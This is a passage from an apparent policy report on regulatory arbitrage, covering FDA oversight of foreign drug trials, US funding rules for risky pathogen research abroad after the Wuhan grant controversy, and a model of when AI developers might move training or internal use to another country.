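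The FDA has also proposed halving its application fee for drugs that had a Phase 1 trial anchored in the United States after 1 October 2027. The discount is worth about $2.3 million, according to the article. But a company pays the fee only when it applies to sell the drug, and six or seven of every 100 drugs entering Phase 1 reach that stage. On average, the discount is therefore worth around $150,000 to a company choosing where to run its first trial. If that trial would cost $3 million at home and half as much in China, the discount would cover a tenth of the difference. Many small companies would gain even less, because the FDA can already waive the fee for their first application.

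Bollyky likes parts of Operation TrialBlazer but says it doesn't fully address the FDA's shortage of staff, which makes reviews slow and unpredictable. The agency's drug centre had 18% fewer staff than at the start of fiscal 2025, and its biologics centre had 16% fewer. The pilot could worsen the shortage, because reviewers would have to comment on several parts of an application before formally reviewing it as a whole.

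If early trials return, that will be evidence of why they left. A company that went to China mainly because the American process was slow and unclear should respond to a faster one. A company that went for cheap hospitals or untreated patients probably won't, and neither will one that wanted to avoid the FDA's scrutiny, unless the agency also lowers its requirements. A senior FDA official told BioSpace that the agency also wanted to remove the "perception or reality" that companies could cut corners by moving abroad, which suggests the agency isn't sure whether they can.

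### Two rules that follow a trial abroad

Other rules require researchers to disclose that a trial exists. A 2007 American law requires the sponsor of a drug trial to register it on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first subject and, in many cases, to post the results later. The law applies if the trial has a site in the United States, is conducted under an IND, or uses a drug made in the United States and exported for the trial. A company that makes pills in New Jersey and ships them to a hospital in Peru for a trial must therefore register it, even if every patient is Peruvian and the company never filed an IND.

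However, Congress exempted Phase 1 trials from the law, and these are the trials the FDA is least likely to know about. The law also doesn't cover a later-phase trial of a Chinese-made drug in China if the trial has no IND. Enforcement has been slow too. The FDA didn't issue its first formal notice of a violation until 2021.

Medical journals had acted earlier. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members' journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it publicly. For trials starting from July 2005, researchers had to register before enrolling anyone. Those with trials already under way had until 13 September to register.

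Researchers responded quickly. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that the number of registered trials rose 73% between May and October 2005, from 13,153 to 22,714. They had no comparison group, but it is hard to think of another reason for so many researchers to register within five months. Most were probably already running their trials, so the increase came from disclosing existing research rather than starting new research.

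The journals' policy worked across borders because researchers everywhere want to publish in those journals, so they couldn't avoid it by moving a trial to another country. The editors later extended the policy to Phase 1 trials, which American law still doesn't cover. But a company that doesn't want to publish a trial can ignore the policy.

| Rule | What brings a trial under it | When the duty arises | A first-in-human trial in Shanghai with a Chinese-made drug and no IND |
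| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IND requirement | A site in the United States | Before the trial | Outside the rule |
| FDA data-acceptance rule | Use of the results in an American application | After the trial | Inside only if the company applies |
| 2007 registration law | A US site, an IND or a US-made drug | Within 21 days of the first enrolment | Outside the rule |
| Journals' policy | The wish to publish in a participating journal | Before the first enrolment | Inside only if the researchers want to publish |

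### What the FDA never sees

The FDA judges a foreign trial after the subjects have taken the drug, so its rule on accepting foreign data protects people only indirectly. It works when a company expects the FDA to reject a careless trial and therefore runs a careful one. If the FDA rejects a trial, the company may repeat it, which exposes another group of people to the same risks.

That threat is strongest for late trials. If the FDA rejects a Phase 3 trial of 2,000 patients, the company loses years of work and perhaps its chance of approval. If the rejected trial was a Phase 1 with 30 volunteers, the company can run another, or may already have used the results to find a buyer. A company that used the trial only to support an IND also has to keep the records for just two years after filing. The rule therefore puts the least pressure on companies in early trials, where the FDA has had no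 earlier opportunity to protect anyone.

The rule also misses trials of drugs that companies drop early. A company that continues developing a drug must submit all its relevant studies, but the FDA can't easily notice that a study is missing if it never knew the study existed. Suppose a company tests a drug in two small trials abroad and several volunteers fall ill in one. Submitting only the other trial would break American rules, but without a public record of both, a reviewer might have no reason to suspect that one was missing.

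In 2008 the FDA considered other ways of overseeing foreign trials and rejected them as too costly or unenforceable. But it could use the journals' method and refuse to count any foreign trial that the company hadn't registered before the first participant received the drug. Companies hoping to sell in the United States would then have to disclose their trials before they knew the results, so there would be a record of the trials that failed. The FDA still couldn't stop a dangerous trial abroad, and a company that didn't plan to sell in the United States would have no reason to register.

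## Grants, audits and funding rules in risky pathogen research

A drug company that wants to sell in the United States has to submit its trial data to the FDA, which can refuse data from a badly run foreign trial. A virologist who makes a bird flu virus more contagious has no product to sell, so no regulator gets a similar chance to reject the work. Governments that want to influence such work in other countries therefore have to attach conditions to their grants, persuade journals to hold back papers, or require a licence before materials or know-how leave the country.

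No public register lists risky virus experiments the way ClinicalTrials.gov lists drug trials, so nobody can count how many moved abroad. But publicly funded scientists have to write applications, progress reports and letters to officials, which auditors and campaigners can later obtain. These documents cover only a handful of projects, though they sometimes show why the researchers chose to work where they did.

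### Two bird flu papers and a Dutch licence

In 2011, two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. That December, a board that advises the American government on biosecurity asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out the detailed methods. The board had no power to forbid publication, and in March 2012 it changed its mind after reading revised versions.

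The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending his paper to Science would be an export under European rules on technology with both civilian and military uses, so he needed a licence. He threatened to publish without one, then applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. His hospital challenged the requirement. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

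Kawaoka faced no similar demand, because American export rules generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish. This difference could draw researchers from Rotterdam to Wisconsin, but the licence hardly hindered Fouchier in the end. Controls on papers also don't affect laboratories that don't want to publish, and they come too late to prevent a laboratory accident, since both teams had made their viruses before anyone debated publication.

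The experiments that started the gain-of-function controversy were done in the Netherlands and the United States, which are unlikely places to go to avoid biosafety rules, so they don't support the idea that scientists were looking for lax oversight. The case of Wuhan is harder to judge.

### The Wuhan grant and the 2014 pause

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, studied how viruses pass from animals to people. In 2014 the NIH gave it a five-year grant to study coronaviruses in Chinese bats, and EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. A few months after the grant was awarded, the American government paused funding for some gain-of-function research. Because the grant came before the pause, the pause did not push this work to China, and this is not a clear case of regulatory arbitrage.

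| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2005 | Peter Daszak, later EcoHealth's president, and Shi Zhengli of the Wuhan institute publish together on bat coronaviruses |
| June 2014 | The NIH grant to EcoHealth begins |
| October 2014 | The White House announces the funding pause |
| July 2016 | The NIH decides that the Wuhan experiments fall outside the pause |
| December 2017 | The NIH lifts the pause |
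| March 2018 | EcoHealth submits the DEFUSE proposal to the Pentagon's research agency |
| April 2020 | The NIH terminates the grant |
| January 2023 | The health department's inspector general publishes an audit |
| September 2023 | The department bars the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years |
| January 2025 | The department bars EcoHealth and Daszak for five years |

The grant began more than four months before the pause, and the collaboration was nine years old by then. The grant's public summary already described infection experiments in cells and mice, as well as sampling of wild bats. So the pause can't have caused the collaboration or the plan to do laboratory experiments.

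The pause covered new federal funding for work that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It applied wherever the laboratory was, so an American grant spent in Wuhan was under the same rule as one spent in North Carolina. American laboratories that had to stop could have handed experiments to their partners in Wuhan, but the move would not have exempted new federal funding from the pause. The White House also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was paying.

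The NIH applied its funding pause to work in Wuhan. In May 2016 its staff warned EcoHealth that some of the experiments it planned there seemed to fall under the pause. EcoHealth disagreed, and in July the NIH accepted its argument, partly because published work on similar hybrid viruses had found them less harmful than the original virus. The agency required the researchers to stop and report immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Critics think the NIH interpreted the pause too leniently. Even if they are right, an American agency made the decision, and EcoHealth did not escape the pause by working in China.

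The best way to find out whether the pause drove research abroad would be to follow every researcher it stopped. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said in 2017 that the pause had covered 21 projects and that the agency had made exceptions for ten. If several of the other 11 had soon restarted in foreign laboratories, that would be strong evidence that the pause had pushed them there. Nobody seems to have published such a follow-up.

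### What the auditors found

The inspector general's 2023 audit covered three NIH grants to EcoHealth totaling about $8 million. The auditors concluded that neither the NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the research effectively. EcoHealth submitted one progress report almost two years late, in August 2021. The report described an experiment in which mice given an altered virus became sicker than mice given the original. The NIH said EcoHealth should have reported this result immediately, but EcoHealth said it had done so in a 2018 report.

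In November 2021 the NIH asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth couldn't get them, although its agreement with the institute was supposed to guarantee access. By then the pandemic had made any request to Wuhan politically sensitive. Scientists and intelligence agencies disagree about whether COVID-19 began with an infected animal or with research in Wuhan, and nobody has proved either explanation.

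The auditors blamed the NIH too. It had decided the experiments didn't qualify for the outside review that the health department required for especially dangerous pathogens, so it never referred them. It had also broken its own procedures when it terminated the grant in 2020.

Oversight of the Wuhan work was therefore weaker in practice than the rules implied. An American university that withheld its notebooks would have risked hundreds of other federal grants, while the Wuhan institute had little American money to lose. But the audit covers what happened after EcoHealth had chosen its partner, so the late report and missing notebooks don't show that EcoHealth went to Wuhan because records would be hard to get. They also harmed EcoHealth, since the health department cited poor monitoring and reporting when it barred the organisation from funding.

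### Cheaper containment in the DEFUSE drafts

The most direct evidence about motive comes from DEFUSE, a proposed project on bat coronaviruses that was never funded. In March 2018, EcoHealth asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for about $14 million for the project, and DARPA rejected the proposal. EcoHealth's partners on the project included the Wuhan institute and Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist at the University of North Carolina. US Right to Know, an advocacy group, obtained earlier drafts of the proposal through freedom of information requests and began publishing them in December 2023.

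Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. At level 2, staff typically wear gloves and lab coats and use a ventilated cabinet for riskier steps. Level 3 adds controlled airflow, restricted entry and often respirators, and costs much more to run. According to US Right to Know, one draft argued that doing this research at level 2 made it highly cost-effective compared with research on other bat viruses. Baric commented that scientists in China might be growing the viruses at level 2, and that this would alarm American researchers.

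In another comment, Daszak reportedly said he wanted to stress the American side of the project so that DARPA would be comfortable with the team. He added that once the money arrived, the partners could decide who did what, and that much of the laboratory testing could be done in Wuhan.

If the drafts are authentic and complete, the applicants knew that containment in Wuhan could be lighter, treated this as a saving, and considered doing more of the work there than they wanted to emphasise to the funder. Shi told Science in 2020 that her laboratory had done its coronavirus research at both biosafety level 2 and the stricter level 3.

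However, the sentence about cost doesn't compare Wuhan with North Carolina. It compares these viruses with other bat viruses, some of which require biosafety level 4. It was also written for a funding application, and applicants tend to present what they already plan to do as good value. Most importantly, the partnership was already 13 years old in 2018, so a saving mentioned in that year's draft can't explain why it began. The drafts are good evidence that the researchers saw lighter containment as an advantage, but weak evidence that they worked in Wuhan because of it.

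### Going where the bats were

The first SARS outbreak began in southern China in 2002, and researchers later found the virus's closest known relatives in horseshoe bats in caves in Yunnan province. Anyone who wants to study these bats has to go there. A foreign team also needs a Chinese partner with permits, trained field staff and stored samples, and Shi's group had all of these. EcoHealth would have had good reason to work with her however strict her laboratory was.

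The bats' location is a better reason for doing the fieldwork in China than for doing the laboratory experiments there. Wuhan is more than 1,000 kilometres from the caves, and scientists can email a genetic sequence. In 2015 Baric's team published experiments it had done in North Carolina using a sequence from Shi's group. So at least some of the laboratory work could have taken place in the United States, under tighter containment.

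EcoHealth also had ordinary reasons to do the laboratory work in Wuhan. Scientists who spend years collecting samples expect to take part in the research that follows, sending live virus out of China requires permits, and wages were lower there. EcoHealth probably formed the partnership because of the bats and kept most of the laboratory work in Wuhan for convenience, with cheaper containment as an added attraction. Giving containment more weight would require a document showing that EcoHealth compared possible laboratories and chose Wuhan for that reason.

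### The 2025 executive order

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, in which he accused the Biden administration of approving research money for China and other countries with little American oversight. The order required agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in "countries of concern", such as China, and in any other country without adequate oversight. Agencies also had to end funding for other life-science research in those countries if it could reasonably threaten public health or security.

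The order treated American laboratories more mildly, only suspending their funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued in June, explained how the agency would terminate or suspend projects. The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) told researchers there that the notice took effect immediately.

The order gave the White House science office 120 days, until early September 2025, to write the new policy. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

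### How the 2026 policy treats foreign laboratories

The U.S. government's policy has two categories of high-risk research. Dangerous gain-of-function research can't receive federal funding anywhere. This category covers research that is intended to achieve, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but this definition can apply to any biological agent. An experiment that could produce one of these outcomes, but doesn't meet the threshold for the first category, counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. An agency can fund it only after a single new federal review board has confirmed that it doesn't belong in the prohibited category.

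The second category, international research of concern, cannot receive federal money. It covers life-science research in a country of concern, and research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The policy defines life sciences so broadly that the ban seems to cover even a safe wheat study or cancer trial in such a country. The ban is stricter than the order, which targeted only research that could reasonably pose a threat.

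The policy is more lenient than the order on research in other countries. The order told agencies to stop funding threatening research wherever national oversight was inadequate. Under the policy, an agency can still fund such research if the laboratory itself meets American biosafety and biosecurity standards and the work isn't dangerous gain-of-function research. A careful institute in a country with weak laws can therefore keep its grant. That is fairer to the institute, but it requires American officials to know what happens inside individual foreign laboratories.

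The policy requires a "risk-based" assessment of the laboratory but leaves the method to each agency and doesn't mention site visits. The FDA can reject a drug trial if it can't inspect the site, but a funding agency could apparently approve a virus laboratory from documents alone. After the trouble over the Wuhan notebooks, this seems a serious gap. Agencies could close it by stating in their guidance that they won't fund risky work at any laboratory that refuses to admit American inspectors.

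Four senior officials, including the director of national intelligence and the health secretary, must draw up the list of countries, institutions and people of concern. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomed the policy but noted that it doesn't define "concern" or name any countries. China will almost certainly be on the list, since the order named it. A researcher with a partner in Vietnam, for example, can't tell from the policy whether that partner will be listed.

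### Certification and penalties

The scientist leading a project must state in writing whether it meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. An official at the institution then certifies the application. Scientists must also name their foreign collaborators and tell the agency if the collaborators change. The federal review board can audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project involves no such research.

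If an experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. EcoHealth had a similar duty under its 2016 condition, and people argued for years about whether it had complied. A fixed deadline would make such disputes easier to settle, although someone would still have to decide whether the result was dangerous enough to report.

A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Each award must also record that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that falsely certifying compliance could therefore lead to claims under the False Claims Act. Under that law, anyone who knowingly lies to obtain federal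 money can owe three times the government's loss. Private citizens can bring the case and keep part of what the government recovers.

This could matter a great deal for work abroad, because a junior researcher who knows about an undeclared experiment in a foreign laboratory would have a financial reason to report it, and would know far more than an auditor in Washington. The government would have trouble collecting damages from a foreign state institute, but it could pursue the American university that signed the certification. So American institutions would have good reason to check their partners, or to stop working with foreign laboratories altogether.

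### Research without federal money

The policy treats the same experiment differently depending on who pays for it and where it takes place.

| Who pays, and where | Treatment under the 2026 policy |
| --- | --- |
| Federal grant, American laboratory | No dangerous gain-of-function research; potentially dangerous work only after federal review |
| Federal grant, country of concern | No life-science research |
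| Federal grant, other foreign country | No dangerous gain-of-function research; other threatening work only if the laboratory meets American standards |
| Private or foreign money, at an institution that also receives federal life-science funding | The institution must identify gain-of-function research that is or may be dangerous and report it to its main federal funder every year |
| Private money, at an institution without federal funding | Equivalent oversight encouraged |

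Institutions in the fourth row must disclose the research, but the policy only encourages them to have plans for stopping it. The agencies will treat the institutions' reports as confidential business information where appropriate, so the public may never see them.

A determined researcher can change funding sources more easily than countries. A company that pays for its own experiments can legally run many of them in Massachusetts, so it has little reason to move to Malaysia. If the policy does drive risky research away, that research would probably move first to the American private sector, which by one estimate already does a quarter of the country's research on human pathogens.

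The executive order does block one route abroad. It requires every life-science grant to include a promise that the recipient doesn't run, take part in or fund foreign research that could cause serious harm and breaks the government's rules. The promise covers the recipient's other activities as well as the grant, so a university that takes federal money for permitted research can't use a donor's money for banned experiments overseas without lying and risking its other grants. But the rule doesn't cover a scientist who resigns to work at a foreign institute, or a company that doesn't seek grants.

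The order also gave officials 180 days to develop a strategy for research without federal funding and to propose any laws they needed. That deadline passed in November 2025. The 2026 policy provides only for a working group to explore the options, including for privately funded research.

### November 2026

According to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, officials planned to implement the policy in mid-November 2026. The policy required agencies to establish the review board by 18 October and publish guidance by 17 November, though another passage gives them until January to issue the guidance. The list of countries and institutions of concern was also due on 17 November. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to appoint the responsible official and set up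 their own review committees.

The NIH appears to have issued no guidance on this policy by 16 November, the day before its deadline. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, includes NIH notices up to that date but no guidance on the policy. It still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to keep monitoring. The NIH may have published the guidance the next day.

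The NIH announced in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous would remain paused until it set its own requirements. Some had been on hold since mid-2025, so the delay affected American scientists whose work the new board might have approved. The NIH did advance a related rule on 13 November, when it told grant recipients that by July 2027 they must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy.

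The vague definitions may prolong the uncertainty even after the guidance appears. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the wording could make it less clear what the government will fund. ASM, the main American society for microbiologists, publicly warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards holding other countries to American standards. But he said that at home the United States should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research.

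A long, unclear pause gives scientists more reason to leave than a short one with clear rules. The pause is also a second chance to study what affected scientists do next, which nobody did after 2014. The NIH knows which projects it flagged, so it could record where those researchers are working in 2028 and who is paying them. This would show whether they had moved abroad, found private money or changed subject. Scientists whose projects were never flagged would make a reasonable comparison group.

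### Does cutting the money mean losing sight of the laboratory?

Opponents of funding bans argue that a grant lets the funder see what a foreign laboratory is doing. Through EcoHealth's grant, the NIH received annual reports on the Wuhan research and could question experiments before they began. Without the grant, the NIH could not have sent its warning letter in 2016 or required the work to stop if a virus grew too well. Scientific ties can also help diplomats. In January 2018, American officials who had visited the Wuhan institute reported to Washington that its new high-security laboratory was short of trained staff.

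But the EcoHealth grant also shows how little a funder may see. The funder received one crucial report almost two years late and never received the notebooks. Reports written by the laboratory and forwarded by its American partner depend on everyone being honest and organised, so they are much less useful when something has gone wrong and the funder most needs them.

How much a funding cut reduces risk depends on whether the laboratory needs the money. The Wuhan institute received around $120,000 a year through EcoHealth, a small sum for a large institute funded mainly by the Chinese state. Withdrawing it was unlikely to stop the institute's virus research, so the United States lost some information for little gain in safety. A small laboratory that relied on an American grant for its riskiest project would probably have to drop the project if it lost the grant.

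A government may also cut funding because it refuses on principle to pay for research it considers reckless, or because it fears that its money and expertise will help a rival build better laboratories. Both concerns are reasonable whether or not the research would continue without American support. They apply much more strongly to virus experiments than to the wheat study or the cancer trial that the ban on countries of concern seems to include.

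Where funding is still legal, the NIH can now oversee foreign partners more directly. Since September 2025, American applicants who want NIH money for foreign partners have had to use a new structure (also described by Harvard Medical School) in which each foreign project gets its own linked award, led by a scientist from that project. Under the old arrangement, the NIH paid EcoHealth, which paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so the NIH had to ask EcoHealth for the institute's notebooks. With a direct award, the NIH could have asked the institute itself and stopped the payments when it refused.

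## A model of when a rule drives activity abroad

Whether researchers or companies move work abroad to avoid a rule depends on how much the rule burdens them, how difficult and expensive it is to move, and what the home government can do afterwards. For example, a virologist who takes banned work abroad risks losing federal grants, and a drug company may lose the American market if the FDA rejects its foreign trial. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) acknowledges that companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules, but its formal model of AI regulation does not include this choice.

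### A game in three steps

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes a game between a government and the companies it regulates. The government moves first. It normally regulates only what happens on its own territory, because it has police, inspectors and good information there, and enforcing a law abroad is expensive.

Each company then decides whether to comply, leave the market or evade the rule. Lancieri and colleagues use "evasion" to mean moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the original one. This definition is nearly the same as regulatory arbitrage, but it excludes a laboratory that moves its work abroad and keeps its funding from home.

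Evasion is harder with physical goods than with digital services. A carmaker can move its factory abroad, but customs officers can still seize the cars at the port. Gambling websites take bets from people in countries that ban online gambling, and governments find it hard to block the sites.

In the last step, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law abroad. For example, an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give emails stored in European data centres to the FBI. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires companies based in the United States to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. American and European competition authorities had already begun to prosecute foreign cartels that raised domestic prices.

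Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare even among digital companies, partly because companies expect governments to respond to it. They don't give a count, but Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, likewise reports that few businesses have moved abroad for laxer pollution rules.

Google Books is their closest example to research. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright. It avoided European copyright liability because it hadn't copied the books in Europe, and it didn't have to move its headquarters or give up its European users. As an American company, it might have scanned most of the books at home anyway, so this isn't proof of arbitrage.

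An AI developer could treat training the same way. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. Lancieri and colleagues think this gives companies a reason to train models elsewhere.

### How states compete over rules

Governments can profit from other countries' strict rules. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and gained well-paid jobs and exports. As more companies came, Ireland had more reason to please them, while other EU countries bore much of the harm. Lancieri and colleagues call this a form of regulatory capture, because the country that makes the rules shares in the companies' gains from moving. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered similar incentives.

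A company can also use this competition without moving. In 2024, technology companies cited the international AI race when they pressed California's governor to veto a safety bill.

Governments could respond by applying all their laws worldwide. But a company selling in 20 countries might then face 20 conflicting sets of rules, and have to make several versions of its product or leave some markets. Lancieri and colleagues expect one of four results:

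- Countries live with each other's different rules, as they mostly do in consumer protection.
- They agree on common rules, as competition authorities have partly done for mergers.
- Companies adopt one large market's strict rule everywhere.
- Each country insists on its own rules, whatever the cost. Google and Meta left China rather than accept its requirements.

For AI, they expect the last of these, with some cooperation between allies, because governments see AI as a matter of national security. In a shorter ProMarket article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold say that President Trump's January 2025 order, which withdrew several AI safety measures, may encourage companies to move operations to the United States. Arbitrage could therefore move AI development into the country as well as out of it, depending on which government is stricter at the time.

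### When a large market's rules spread abroad

Strict rules don't always drive companies away. After the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple put the connector on new iPhones everywhere, although it could have kept its old one outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, in *The Brussels Effect* (2012), introduced the term for this kind of spread, in which companies apply a European rule worldwide without any other government requiring it. Bradford sets out five conditions:

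- **A large market.** Europe's rules on scrapping old cars influenced Japanese and Korean carmakers, which sold many cars there. They hardly affected American carmakers, which sold almost none.
- **The capacity to enforce rules**, including the power to shut companies out.
- **A preference for strict rules.** A company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell everywhere else too.
- **A target that can't move.** European consumers stay in Europe, whereas a tax on financial trades could send the trading elsewhere.
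- **A product or practice that is hard to split by market.** Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemical rules. But an employer can easily give its European staff longer holidays than its staff elsewhere.

The fourth condition explains why a drug company can escape a rule on trials more easily than a rule on sales. The company can move its trials abroad, but its customers stay in the country that made the rule.

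Whether research is easy to split between standards depends on the rule. A company can't get proper consent from a patient for the FDA and skip it for the local regulator, so one standard has to cover the whole trial. But it can run separate trials to different standards, as the maker of Surfaxin planned to do in Europe and Latin America. Disclosure can be easy or hard to split. If one country makes a developer publish its safety tests, people everywhere can read them, whereas a confidential report may stay with the regulator that received it.

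Before the AI Act passed, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of it would spread beyond the EU, because a developer making a separate European version might have to change something basic early on and then maintain two systems. They expected this mainly for some of the products that the draft law classed as high-risk, which they put at 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

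Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, is more doubtful. He argues that AI's risks are less well defined than those of earlier digital technologies, and that the Act is mostly procedural and leaves much open. He expects countries to borrow from one another rather than follow Europe.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of the companies that mention the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. This shows that foreign companies are paying attention to the Act, which they must follow to sell in Europe, but not that they follow it elsewhere. The article acknowledges that some companies have responded to EU technology rules with Europe-only versions.

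### When moving pays

The inequality below is an invented illustration, not something that Bradford or Lancieri and colleagues propose. A company gains by moving an activity abroad if:

C > R + qV + pS

- C is the cost of the home rule, counting only what the company would avoid by moving.
- R is the cost of moving.
- q is the chance that the home regulator refuses the product or data because of the move.
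- V is the value of the home market to the company.
- p is the chance of a penalty for evasion and S is its size, so pS is the expected penalty.

All the amounts below are made up and in millions of dollars.

| Case | C | R | V | Moving pays if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug trial, no penalty | 30 | 5 | 1,000 | q is below 2.5% |
| AI model sold at home, no penalty | 500 | 100 | 20,000 | q is below 2% |
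| AI model used only internally | 500 | 100 | None at stake | pS is below 400 |

The drug company saves 25 by moving its trial, and it faces no penalty because the move is legal. If moving also brings a 2.5% chance of losing a market worth 1,000, the expected loss is 25, and the company gains nothing on average.

This assumes that the drug would otherwise reach the market. Of the drugs about to enter a first-in-human trial, only six or seven in 100 will get through all three phases. That lowers the expected value of the market to about 65, so moving is worthwhile unless the chance of refusal exceeds 38%. The FDA's rule on foreign data is therefore a much weaker deterrent in Phase 1 than in Phase 3.

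R can also be negative. If the trial cost 15 less in China before counting any home rule, R would fall from 5 to −10. The company would then move the trial there even if the home rule cost it nothing, as long as q was below 1%, so the move would be ordinary offshoring rather than regulatory arbitrage.

A developer that sells its model at home saves $400 million by moving, but a 2% chance of losing a market worth $20 billion offsets that saving. If the developer uses the model only internally, the regulator has no sale to block, so moving is unprofitable only if the expected penalty exceeds $400 million. If the government has a one-in-ten chance of proving a breach, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. According to The Brussels Times, fines for the worst breaches of the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Under a similar limit, a company with a turnover of $20 billion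 would owe at most $1.4 billion, well below the $4 billion needed.

One in ten may even be too high. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that regulators usually have to prove a breach, while developers know far more than regulators do about their own data and training methods. A breach would probably be even harder to prove if the model ran in a foreign data centre.

For pathogen research, V is the grant money at risk. Suppose a rule costs a university 2 and moving an experiment costs 1. If the university could lose only that project's grant, worth 2, moving pays when the chance of losing it is below 50%. If it could lose all its federal grants, worth 500, the threshold falls to 0.2%. The promise in the 2025 executive order covers everything a grant recipient does, so it could deter a university far more than a condition on one project would.

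### Costs that moving doesn't avoid

If a government requires disclosure before the sale of any AI model, wherever it was trained, a developer that wants to sell there gains nothing by moving its training. C is zero because the duty is the same in every location. But the requirement works only for models that return to the home market, and the FDA's rule on foreign data has the same limit.

R is the cost of moving one activity, which can be much less than the cost of moving a company. If the developer only has to rent foreign servers for its internal model while its staff stay at home, R might be 10 instead of 100. The expected penalty would then have to exceed 490. Actual costs would depend partly on the supply of chips and electricity abroad.

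A bare duty to disclose should drive away less activity than a duty to get approval. Suppose it costs a developer 20 to write up tests it has already done and 100 to move. The developer will stay, even if nobody enforces the rule. If it had to wait for approval, the delay could cost it hundreds of millions.

Disclosure can cost more than the paperwork, though. If rivals learn a training method worth 150 to the developer, C rises from 20 to 170. If the report also creates a 5% chance that the government will halt an internal model worth 4,000, C rises by a further 200 to 370, and moving pays unless the expected penalty exceeds 270. Keeping the reports confidential would prevent much of the loss from exposed secrets, but the government can't remove the risk of intervention without giving up the power to act on what it learns.

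### What the inequality leaves out

A company or researcher can also drop the activity, as many academic doctors in Europe probably did with some of their trials after the 2004 directive. R was too high for them to leave, but C was too high for some of their trials to go ahead. A government that looked only for relocation would have missed the dropped trials.

The inequality also covers only a single choice by the developer, whereas Lancieri and colleagues expect the government to respond. If the developer with the internal model pays 100 to move and the government then extends its rule abroad, the developer has spent the 100 and still has to comply. Even without a penalty, moving stops being worthwhile once the chance of such an extension reaches 80%, because the expected saving falls from 500 to 100, which only covers the cost of the move. A believable warning could keep the activity at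 home before any new law passes, though the legal means of carrying it out differ between countries.

The model also omits factors that are harder to quantify. Researchers may refuse to relocate, or resign if they think their employer is hiding something. Customers and investors may distrust a company that moves its riskiest work out of sight. A small company might stay even if moving would be more profitable on average, because losing the home market could bankrupt it. And nobody deciding whether to move would know q or p to within a percentage point.

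Retaliation by other governments can also affect how firmly the home government enforces its rules. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* reports that the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, and that the American commerce secretary then told European officials that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depended on further changes to their digital rules. Under pressure from the United States and American technology companies, the European Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 for a package that weakened the Act, according to PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*. If companies expect a government to give way, they will assume that q and p are lower than the law suggests. When the threshold is only 2%, a small change in those estimates could make them move.

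## Evidence on moving AI training and internal use abroad

No developer is known to have moved the training or internal use of an AI model abroad to escape a disclosure law. There has been little time for this to happen, because California's law took effect only in January 2026. That law requires the largest developers to publish safety information and report on risks from internal use. A move could also go unnoticed, because companies rarely announce where they train a model. The evidence therefore comes from developers that went abroad for other reasons and from companies that threatened to leave.

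### Chinese models trained in Southeast Asia

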